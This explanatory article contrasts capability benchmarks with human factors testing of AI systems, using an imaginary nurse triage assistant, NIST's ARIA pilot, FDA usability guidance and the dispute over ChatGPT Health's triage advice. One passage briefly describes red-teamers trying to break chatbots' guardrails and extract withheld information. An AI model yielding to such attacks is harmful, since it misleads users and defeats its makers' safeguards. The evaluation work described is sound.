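# Human factors testing and capability benchmarks: two ways of evaluating AI systems

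## What are the two kinds of test?

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) test it in two main ways. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers run a model on the tasks, without human participants, and report how well it did. In human factors testing, testers ask the kind of people who will use a system to do realistic tasks with it, and measure how those people perform, including their errors, their workload, what they notice and what they decide. Machine learning researchers developed benchmarks so that they could compare rival programs on the same tasks. Human factors testing comes from engineering psychology, and its early subjects were pilots.

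Much of the vocabulary of human factors comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The context of use covers the users of a system, their goals and tasks, their equipment and their surroundings. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily given users reach given goals in a given context of use. A use error is an action, or failure to act, by the user that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. ISO avoids the phrase "user error" so as not to blame the user in advance.

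### What a score of 95% leaves open

Take an imaginary assistant for triage nurses, who decide as patients arrive at a hospital which of them need a doctor at once and which can wait. A nurse types in the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, and the assistant recommends a level of urgency. Before selling it, the developer ran it on 1,000 written cases for which a panel of doctors had agreed the right level. The assistant matched the panel on 950 of them, so it is right on 95% of test cases. A hospital that knows only this figure does not know:

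- Whether nurses enter the right details. Each test case arrived complete and clearly written. A real patient may mention the chest pain last, after the nurse has typed "indigestion".
- Whether nurses notice when the recommendation is wrong.
- Whether they accept it when it is right but clashes with their own first impression.
- Whether they still cope when the ward is full and the phone is ringing.
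- Whether a nurse in the first week of the job gets the same benefit as one with twenty years at the desk.
- Which cases make up the 5%. Fifty sprains marked too urgent would waste doctors' time, while fifty heart attacks marked as able to wait could kill people. The developer can settle this from the benchmark results, with no nurse in the room. The other gaps need people.

The same benchmark score can lead to different results depending on what the nurses do. In a hypothetical example, the assistant scores 95% on the benchmark, and 1,000 real patients resemble the test cases, so it gets 950 right and 50 wrong. If the nurses correct 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly overrule 10 of the good recommendations, 980 patients get the right level, or 98%. If they correct only 10 mistakes and wrongly overrule 60 good recommendations, the total is 900, or 90%, which is worse than the assistant alone.

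### Five differences

| | Capability benchmark | Human factors testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the testers test | A model, sometimes with its tools | People using a system in a stated context of use |
| Who supplies the input | The benchmark's makers, in advance | The participants, as they work |
| What the testers score | The model's outputs | What people do and decide, and at what cost in time and effort |
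| Variation between people | None, since no people take part | Part of the result |
| Decision the result serves | Which model to pick, or whether a new version is better | What to fix in a design, or whether its users can use it safely |

ISO defines usability as an outcome of use, so a product has none on its own, although good design contributes to it. A benchmark score belongs to the model, so the triage assistant scores 95% whether a teaching hospital or a rural clinic buys it. The two can differ widely. Under controlled conditions, a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was about as accurate as human specialists. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls the same system "unusable" in clinics in Thailand. Researchers found the causes, which lay in the clinics and their surroundings, only when they went into the field.

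The source of the input matters more than it might seem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared fixed and free input on the same chatbots in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST (2025) reported. One chatbot planned meals. In what NIST calls model testing, in effect a tiny benchmark, it received eight set prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, among them one for a coeliac patient and one asking for them "the more raw, the better". In field testing, people received only a goal, to plan a meal that suited their own diet, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. A second chatbot discussed television series without giving away the plot, and a third planned trips. NIST also had red-teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, attack all three. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the field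 testers filled in a questionnaire. NIST turned the results into scores from 0 to 10 for the risk that a chatbot was not valid and reliable, with higher scores worse:

| Chatbot | Fixed prompts, annotators | Red team, annotators | Field test, annotators | Field test, users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

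NIST warns against comparing the chatbots with one another because each had a different task, but the rows are still informative. The annotators' labels made the meal planner look much riskier on the fixed prompts than with ordinary users, and the other two chatbots look safer. This is probably because the meal prompts were full of awkward requests, while the three TV prompts and five travel prompts were mostly tame. Sixteen prompts and three chatbots are too few to show that either method is harsher in general, but they suggest that a score on fixed prompts depends heavily on who wrote them.

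The last two columns show that users of the TV guide judged it more harshly than the annotators did, while users of the other two applications judged them more kindly. But a questionnaire item such as "I trust the application" records an opinion, and ARIA's field test relied on such items more than a full human factors test would. A stricter measure is what people did with the output. On a benchmark, the triage assistant loses a point for a wrong recommendation even if the nurse corrects it and no patient suffers, and it gains a point for a right one even if the nurse misreads it and the patient has to wait.

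Benchmarks also can't measure how results differ between users, because their scores vary only with the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the lack of assurance about how a system performs for different groups of users among the weaknesses of current practice. NIST designed ARIA's field tests partly to find out which users an interaction helped or harmed. If 20 experienced nurses use the triage assistant well but 5 temporary staff follow every wrong recommendation, the average over all 25 may look acceptable, even though the important finding is that the temporary staff followed the assistant's errors.

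Benchmarks are suited to choosing between models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. Human factors tests inform two other decisions. Formative tests, run during design, help designers decide what to fix. Validation tests, run on the final design, support a judgement that the intended users can use the product safely.

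The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already treats these as separate questions. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) describe a maker that improves the algorithm in its software for spotting gut lesions but leaves the screen unchanged. That maker does not have to submit new test data from users. A maker that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome programming display with a colour touch screen must run a new validation study, because the change affects critical tasks, which are tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The distinction is sensible for most devices, but it assumes that people use a tool the same way however often it is right. That is doubtful for software that gives advice, because a nurse who has learned over months that the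 assistant rarely errs may well stop checking it.

### From cockpits to human-centred design

During the Second World War the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why American pilots operated the wrong controls, and shaped the controls so that pilots could recognise them by touch. Conventional aeroplanes still have controls shaped this way, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). In July 1945 the psychologists Walter Grether and Paul Fitts arrived at Wright Field in Ohio to form a psychology branch. In 1947 Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors pilots had made in operating controls.

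For their companion study of instruments, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones collected 270 anonymous, first-hand accounts in which pilots described in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, with 36 cases. Another 47 were reversals, in which the pilot read an instrument backwards and so made the problem worse. Fitts and Jones found such errors among pilots of every level of experience and concluded that better instruments could eliminate most of them. Because the study relied on what pilots remembered and chose to report, it is much better evidence of the kinds of error pilots made than of how often they made them.

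The public took time to learn this lesson. A newspaper ran the Air Force's findings on pilots' mistakes under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, although in half of the errors it described, pilots had used the wrong control, such as lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear.

In the 1950s, engineers began applying the analysis of human error to nuclear weapons assembly, then to nuclear power, and more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 (National Research Council, *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process*, 2007). Later work extended this analysis to computers. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the 1947 categories of pilot error to drivers and computer users, and found that the categories of control error carried over well and those of instrument-reading error less well. The first edition of ISO's usability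 standard (1998) covered visual display terminals, and the 2018 edition extends to all kinds of systems, products and services.

A sister standard, ISO 9241-210, describes human-centred design, in which developers start from the needs of users and apply human factors knowledge throughout. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluators should borrow this approach rather than invent their own. Few AI developers had adopted it by 2022, when the National Academies committee found that they did not commonly analyse the context of use.

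### From fingerprints to agents

Benchmarks rest on the simpler idea that everyone should take the same test. NIST's evaluations of AI began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and NIST still builds them around common tasks, data and metrics so that research groups do not each have to devise their own. Machine learning researchers widely adopted this practice. In the ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, teams competed to sort the same photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers came to judge progress in computer vision by the results.

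Language models brought broader tests. In 2026, NIST statisticians collected data on the uncertainty of benchmark scores using 22 leading models and three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). Models may see the questions in public tests during training, so NIST launched a programme in 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from the models beforehand, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported.

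The newest benchmarks test agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These benchmarks give testers more to control. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, lists the software around the model and the sealed environment in which it runs among the extra considerations. An agent benchmark resembles real work more than a quiz does, but the testers still fix the tasks and the scoring in advance, and nobody works alongside the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points to a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in deployment.

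### Ratings, baselines and red teams

Many AI evaluations involve people but are not human factors tests. Annotators, for instance, read a model's outputs and rank or label them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, class annotators as data workers, distinct from the end users who bring their own goals to a model. The two roles are easy to confuse, and Choong and colleagues put "human evaluations and user testing feedback" under one heading in their list of methods. Suppose triage nurses sit in a quiet office and mark 500 of the assistant's recommendations as good or bad. Their expert grades may be useful, but they don't show what the nurses would do with a recommendation when a patient is in front of them.

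A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark without the model's help. If nurses sorted the same 1,000 written cases and got 88% right, the developer could advertise that its assistant beats nurses. That comparison tests the nurses and the assistant separately, but the hospital intends to use them together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of the capability thresholds AI developers and governments use in safety policy refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the expert in the comparison has AI. In AI evaluation, randomized controlled trials, also known as human uplift studies, randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure the difference. Such a trial is a human factors test when the participants resemble the real users and the tasks are realistic.

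Red-teaming resembles real use most closely, because people use the actual system, though testers can automate parts of it. NIST told its red-teamers to find vulnerabilities and make the chatbots' guardrails fail. With the TV guide, they tried to extract spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information, and then reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. A red team for the triage assistant might try to talk it into sending a healthy person to the front of the queue, and a hospital should want to know whether that works. But a nurse who is trying to get the right answer fails in other ways, such as leaving out a medicine or mistaking a level 2 for a level 4, and a red team would find those failures only by accident.

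## How does a capability benchmark work, and what can its score show?

A developer produces a score such as the triage assistant's 95% by choosing tasks, setting the prompt and any tools, collecting the model's answers, scoring them and averaging the scores. Different choices at any of these steps can change the result, sometimes by more than the reported margin of error.

### From tasks to a score

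Developers choose an ability to measure and pick tasks to represent it. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, represents multi-step mathematical reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to meet a request. In 12.3%, the developers took their questions only from datasets that were already available. Reusing questions saves work but can bias the test. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on questions from such an exam and still fail with larger numbers.

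Testers then write the prompt, deciding how to word the instructions, what form the answer must take and whether to include solved examples. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study that, unlike theirs, included solved examples. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On four others, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly, the average was only 0.25, probably because models without examples formatted their answers differently. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. When testing agents, testers must also choose the tools and set the time limit and number of attempts.

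Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers can reduce the randomness, or ask each question several times and average the scores.

There are three common ways to score an answer:

- **An answer key.** A program checks whether the answer matches the right one. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of benchmarks, often alongside other methods.
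- **Unit tests.** These are short programs that run the code a model has written and check what it does. They accept any solution that passes, but they miss faults that their authors didn't think to check for.
- **A model judge.** A second language model grades free text against written criteria. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used one to grade 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users, which are language models playing the human. Where experts reviewed the verdicts, their majority agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time. The remaining disagreements would do little harm to a comparison of models if they cancelled out, but a judge that overrates long answers will help the same wordy models every time.

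Finally, the developer averages the results across questions. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that a plain average treats every question as equally informative. They re-analysed the results of seven small models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task but received a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

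### The margin of error

If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases.

Suppose the developer had tested the triage assistant on 500 cases instead of 1,000 and it had still scored 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or 0.0097, so the margin is about ±1.9 points and the interval runs from 93.1% to 96.9%. With all 1,000 cases the margin is still ±1.4 points, since halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

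A comparison between two models needs its own margin of error. If a rival scores 93% on a separate set of 500 cases, the two-point gap has a margin of about ±2.9 points and could easily be due to chance. The developer can narrow the margin by giving both models the same 500 cases and looking only at those where one is right and the other wrong. If the assistant alone is right on 11 cases and the rival alone on one, the gap is still two points but the margin is about ±1.3.

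These calculations are simple, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. It also excludes benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the testers drew them at random from the population they care about. Asking about each of 500 cases ten times produces 5,000 answers but only 500 independent cases. Only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used random selection even in part.

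The interval therefore doesn't extend to a hospital with different patients. Suppose the assistant is right on 98% of adults and 68% of children, and children make up 10% of the test cases. Its score is 95%. In a hospital where 30% of the patients are children, the same assistant would be right 89% of the time, far outside the interval. The interval doesn't cover different users either, because no nurse took part. Testing 100,000 cases would cut the margin to about ±0.1 points but wouldn't fix either problem.

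Jo and Wilson write the score on a single question as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's true score on that question and εᵢ is random error. The terms in between are shifts due to the phrasing of the question (xᵢ), settings such as the amount of randomness (h), and context such as earlier instructions (c). Adding questions averages out the random error. It doesn't reliably average out the effect of phrasing, because a benchmark usually words each question one way and the same few people write them all. If doctors wrote all 500 triage cases in tidy clinical prose, the score includes whatever help the assistant gets from tidy clinical prose.

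### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The triage cases might test clinical judgement, or they might mostly test whether a model can spot the alarming phrase in a well-written summary. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as the definition of "harmlessness" is. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered evidence that the test was valid.

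One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which other benchmarks it agrees with. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the agreement should be weaker with a benchmark of something else. When Desai and colleagues tested this on their 53 models, benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning ranked the models so similarly that the results barely distinguished the two. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed weakly or not at all. A developer could therefore report a good score for "bias" or "refusal" that another test with the same label would not reproduce.

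The researchers also looked at BBQ, which tests for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

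A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes a benchmark measures what its name says. The weak agreement among safety tests is harder to interpret, since "safety" may cover several unrelated things, each of which some benchmark measures well. Benchmarks of over-refusal, which measure whether a model turns down harmless requests, passed the check because they gave clearly different rankings from benchmarks of refusal, as their designers intended.

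### Leaked and worn-out tests

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite a trial in which models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores. Developers can also overfit to a test whose questions aren't in the training data, by keeping whichever training methods raise the score.

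Benchmark makers can hold some questions back, as NIST does in its new programme, or generate new ones with software. They can also plant a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test files and remove them from training data. A buyer of the triage assistant has reason to ask where the developer got the cases, because if they came from a published textbook, the answers may have been in the model's training data.

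A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. For a score of 99% on 500 cases, the margin of error is about ±0.9 points, nearly as large as the one point left to gain. Mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. If 2% of the "right" answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 98%. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Their 53 models included some very small ones, so a comparison of only leading models would probably have had to drop more benchmarks.

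### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice. The test, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 short case descriptions in pairs, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without. The researchers ran each case in 16 variations, for a total of 960 conversations. They changed the patient's race and gender, and included or left out a remark that might sway the advice and an obstacle to getting care.

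The prompt required the chatbot to answer with one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question. Three doctors had decided the correct level of care for each case, allowing two adjacent levels where either was reasonable.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Healthcare Brew (2026) gave the figure as 52%. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all from four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 answers that recommended too little urgency, 28 were about asthma.

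The 64 answers are not independent, because 16 versions of one vignette are not 16 separate emergencies. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 6 points, while taking the chatbot's miss rates on the four vignettes (81%, 94%, 31% and 0%) as the sample gives about 22 points. One of the journal's reviewers raised much the same objection, noting that the variations had little effect on the advice.

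The reviewer also doubted that patients would write such prompts, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested only one prompt template and had chosen fixed answers to make scoring reproducible. They added the format to the paper's limitations. They also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and bacterial meningitis, and the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Pooling these with the original 64 lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither rate estimates how often the product fails people in an emergency, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

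According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that the product would probably do no better in real use, because patients' messages are often less complete and clear than the study's vignettes. They had no data from real patients to test this.

A team centred on Macquarie University in Sydney then varied the format. In the first version of their paper, in March 2026, they attributed the measured failure to the format rather than the models. In a later revision, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) added a second experiment and attributed only part of the failure to the format.

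In the first experiment, five models each answered an asthma case the researchers had written, 25 times by picking a lettered option and 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room 4 times when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. Gemini 3 Flash did so 6 times with letters and 25 times in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0 times and 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

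The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and six models. The researchers kept the medical facts the same and changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both:

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Too little urgency, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
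| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the models look worse. In every free-text miss, the model judges had graded the advice as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the models had typically advised patients to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency room if, for example, a glucose reading was high, and the scale has no letter for that combination. Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply.

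Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, so their experiments don't show that its advice is sound. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The answer format also affects models differently. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026), a related study of small open models, found that multiple choice helped two of them and hurt a third, whose performance recovered when the researchers shuffled the answer letters.

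The original test did find a specific weakness. ChatGPT Health advised a patient with worsening asthma to wait for a doctor's appointment in 28 of 32 forced-choice runs. In the second experiment, the other models also tended to rate the asthma vignette without measurements below D in every format. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the only defensible answer for asthma, so some of the "error" may be disagreement among doctors. The evidence can't support the broader claim that the chatbot fails in half of emergencies.

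### What benchmarks do well

The Sydney team could check the Mount Sinai result because benchmarks are easy to repeat. In their second experiment, they collected 2,520 answers by giving the same models the same cases in different formats. A nurse who has already triaged a case can't judge it afresh in a second format. Benchmarks are also fast. The Mount Sinai team ran its main test in three days. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processor time, or about a day on 44 chips, to help collect results from 53 models.

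Benchmarks are quick to run, which makes them well suited to comparing models. Jo and Wilson describe the view, held by some researchers, that a benchmark is an engineering tool that need only be quick and produce scores that roughly track later performance, even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Such a benchmark is a reasonable basis for a developer's choice between two versions of a model, but a weaker one for telling a hospital that a product is safe.

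Benchmarks can also cover rare cases. If a condition affects one in 10,000 arrivals, a trial in which 20 nurses each see 50 ordinary patients will probably not include it. For a benchmark, a developer can write 300 cases of it. If the assistant gets all 300 right, the standard-error formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three", which says that with no failures in n independent cases, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, here 1%. A benchmark can include thousands of rare cases spread over many conditions, far more than most tests with people could cover.

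A fixed test also catches regressions, which are new faults caused by an update. If a new version of the assistant raises the score on the 1,000 cases from 95% to 96%, it may have fixed 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. The developer can read those 20 before release to see whether any involve heart attacks. Online products need repeated testing because their makers can change them at any time. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the textbook emergencies more than two weeks after the main run, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have updated the chatbot in between. Repeating the asthma cases on the same day as the textbook emergencies would have helped to show whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed.

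Benchmark evidence is most direct when a system acts without a user. A hospital might have the assistant sort referral letters and book appointments overnight, with no nurse to catch its mistakes or overrule its good decisions. AI-alone accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right by itself, would then be close to what the hospital needs to know. The test would have to use letters like the hospital's own and include the real booking software. The hospital would still need a test with patients to find out whether they understood the appointment letters and turned up on the right day.

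## How do tests with users find usability problems and use errors?

A team that tests the triage assistant with nurses does much of its work before the first session, when it decides whom to recruit, what surroundings to recreate and which mistakes could hurt a patient. The imaginary programme below follows steps from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised its definitions in August 2026 but did not change its core expectations about testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

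### Working out what could go wrong

The team first studies the context of use by visiting three emergency departments, watching nurses triage with their existing software, and asking them afterwards why they did what they did. The team learns that agency nurses often cover the desk at night, that phone calls and patients interrupt nurses every few minutes, and that nurses often start typing before the patient has finished talking.

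The team next does a task analysis, which breaks the work into steps: open the patient's record, enter the complaint, enter the vital signs, read the recommended level, and accept or change it. For each step, the team asks what a nurse could get wrong, in what circumstances, and what harm might result. In the FDA's example of a blood glucose meter, the last steps are interpreting the number and deciding what to do about it. These mental steps are easy to leave out because they involve no physical action.

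Safety reports suggest that data entry deserves as much attention as the assistant's output. Researchers analysed 266 safety events involving medical AI that manufacturers, clinicians and patients had reported to the FDA. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. Such reports can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

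The team records its answers in a use-related risk analysis. Fiala and Maiorana describe a table with a row for each task, which developers keep updating as they discover new hazards. A shortened version for the assistant might look like this:

| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? | Design response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the complaint | Nurse types "indigestion" and doesn't add the chest pain mentioned later | Patient with a heart attack waits | Yes | Ask about chest pain whenever the complaint is indigestion |
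| Enter vital signs | Nurse types an oxygen level of 98% instead of 89% | Patient short of oxygen waits | Yes | Read the value directly from the monitor |
| Read the level | Nurse takes level 2 for level 4 | Urgent patient waits | Yes | Show "see within 10 minutes" beside the number |
| Accept or change the level | Nurse accepts a level that is too low | Urgent patient waits | Yes | Show which symptoms led to the level |
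| Print the wristband | Nurse picks the wrong printer | Short delay | No | Remember the last printer |

The FDA marks tasks as critical by the severity of the harm alone, because the probability of a use error is so hard to estimate. The National Research Council's *Methods for Evaluation* (2007) describes failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team rates each error for severity and frequency and multiplies the two. On scales of 1 to 5, a fatal mistake that the team thinks is very rare scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a minor annoyance that happens most days scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the team fixes the annoyance first. That order would be wrong even if the estimates were good, and the National Research Council calls estimates of likelihood "very unreliable". However, judging by severity alone makes the list of critical tasks long in triage, where a mistake at nearly every step can kill someone.

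A team can also work backwards from the harm by drawing a fault tree. The harm, "patient with a heart attack waits", goes at the top, and the ways it could happen go below it. If the assistant rates 4% of heart attacks too low and nurses accept 60% of those ratings, that branch accounts for 2.4% of heart attack patients being sent to the waiting room. If nurses also misread 1% of the correct ratings, a second branch adds about another 1%. A benchmark could supply the 4%, but the team has to watch nurses to get the 60%.

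Both methods depend on the team's ability to imagine use errors, and the FDA warns that these errors often surprise the analysts. This is the main reason to test with users.

### Formative tests

The National Research Council gives five to eight people from each user group as a typical sample for a formative test. The team builds a mock-up of the screen and recruits six nurses. Each triages invented patients while thinking aloud, so the designers can hear what the nurse expects to happen next. The developer's employees may take part at this stage, although they know the product too well to be reliable stand-ins for users.

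Observers record three kinds of event: use errors, which are the most important, close calls and difficulties. A close call is an error or difficulty that could have led to harm if the user hadn't recovered in time. Difficulties include hesitation, confusion and repeated attempts, even when the nurse eventually completes the task. After the tasks, an interviewer asks the nurse about each event, using neutral questions such as "What happened?"

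Suppose six nurses test a mock-up that recalculates only when someone presses "Update". One nurse, who doesn't know this, mistypes an oxygen level as 98%, corrects it to 89%, sees "level 4" still on the screen and sends the patient to the waiting room. Another does the same but spots the button before the patient leaves, which is a close call. A third presses it straight away but mentions in the interview that it was a guess. Observers who counted only use errors would record one apparently careless slip, but from the close call and the interview they can see that three nurses ran into the same design fault.

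The team needs to trace the error to something it can redesign, such as the button, rather than to the nurse's inattention. The FDA prefers changes that remove the hazard, such as recalculating automatically. Its second choice is a protective measure, such as hiding the old level until the nurse presses "Update". Instructions and training come last because people forget them.

The team chooses automatic recalculation and tests it on six new nurses. Nobody acts on an out-of-date level this time, but two nurses miss a change from level 4 to level 2 while looking at the patient, so the fix has created a new way to make the same mistake. In the next version, the nurse has to acknowledge any change in level, and the team tests again.

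Some errors don't lead to a redesign. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe even though they have read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA judges that changing the meter further would probably not help, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk of infection. In another example, the error is an artefact of the test: a participant doesn't check an expiry date because they didn't expect the testers to supply expired parts. A developer could easily mislabel real use errors as artefacts, and the FDA treats a long list of artefacts as a sign that the test was unrealistic and may need repeating.

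### The validation test

The team then runs the validation test, which has stricter rules. Participants must resemble the real users, perform every critical task and work in realistic conditions. The FDA rules out thinking aloud because nurses don't narrate their work on a normal shift. It also bars the developer's employees from participating, except in rare cases.

The FDA's general minimum is 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Agency nurses know the software less well than permanent staff, so the team counts them as a separate group and recruits 30 nurses in all. It builds a mock triage desk with actors as patients, a ringing phone and a queue. Real users will get a 20-minute training video, so the participants watch the same video and come back for the test the next day, when they may have forgotten some of it.

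The team decides in advance what counts as success on each task. It also has to test knowledge that an observer can't see. For example, nurses need to know if the assistant isn't suitable for babies. Watching a nurse who doesn't use it on a baby during the session won't show whether the nurse knows this, so the interviewer asks an open question afterwards about which patients it suits.

Suppose two agency nurses enter a patient's details in the record of another patient with the same surname, and neither notices. This is a use error on a critical task, so the team can't resolve it by promising a fix in the next version. The FDA doesn't accept "additional training" either, unless new test data show that the training works. The team adds the date of birth and a photograph to the top of the screen, then repeats the relevant part of the test. If the team had skipped the formative rounds, it would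 probably have found many more faults now, and its expensive validation test would have become a formative one.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

Testers run this kind of validation test mainly to find dangerous errors. To compare two designs or check one against a target, they also measure the three parts of usability.

Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people do the task. If 15 nurses triage eight patients each and give 111 of the 120 the right level, effectiveness is 92.5%. Efficiency relates that result to the resources used, usually time. Suppose nurses take four minutes per patient and get 95% right with one version of the screen, but take three minutes and get 90% right with another. In an hour, a nurse using the slower version triages 15 patients, about 14 of them correctly, while a nurse using the faster one triages 20, 18 of them correctly. The faster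 version produces more correct decisions per hour, but it also produces two wrong ones instead of fewer than one. The National Research Council treats the measures as separate, with a relative importance that depends on the context of use. In an emergency department, the extra mistakes may well matter more than the extra patients.

Testers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire. One of the best known is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. It has ten statements, and the user answers each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and earn the answer minus 1. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the answer. One nurse's answers might be:

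| Statement, in brief | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
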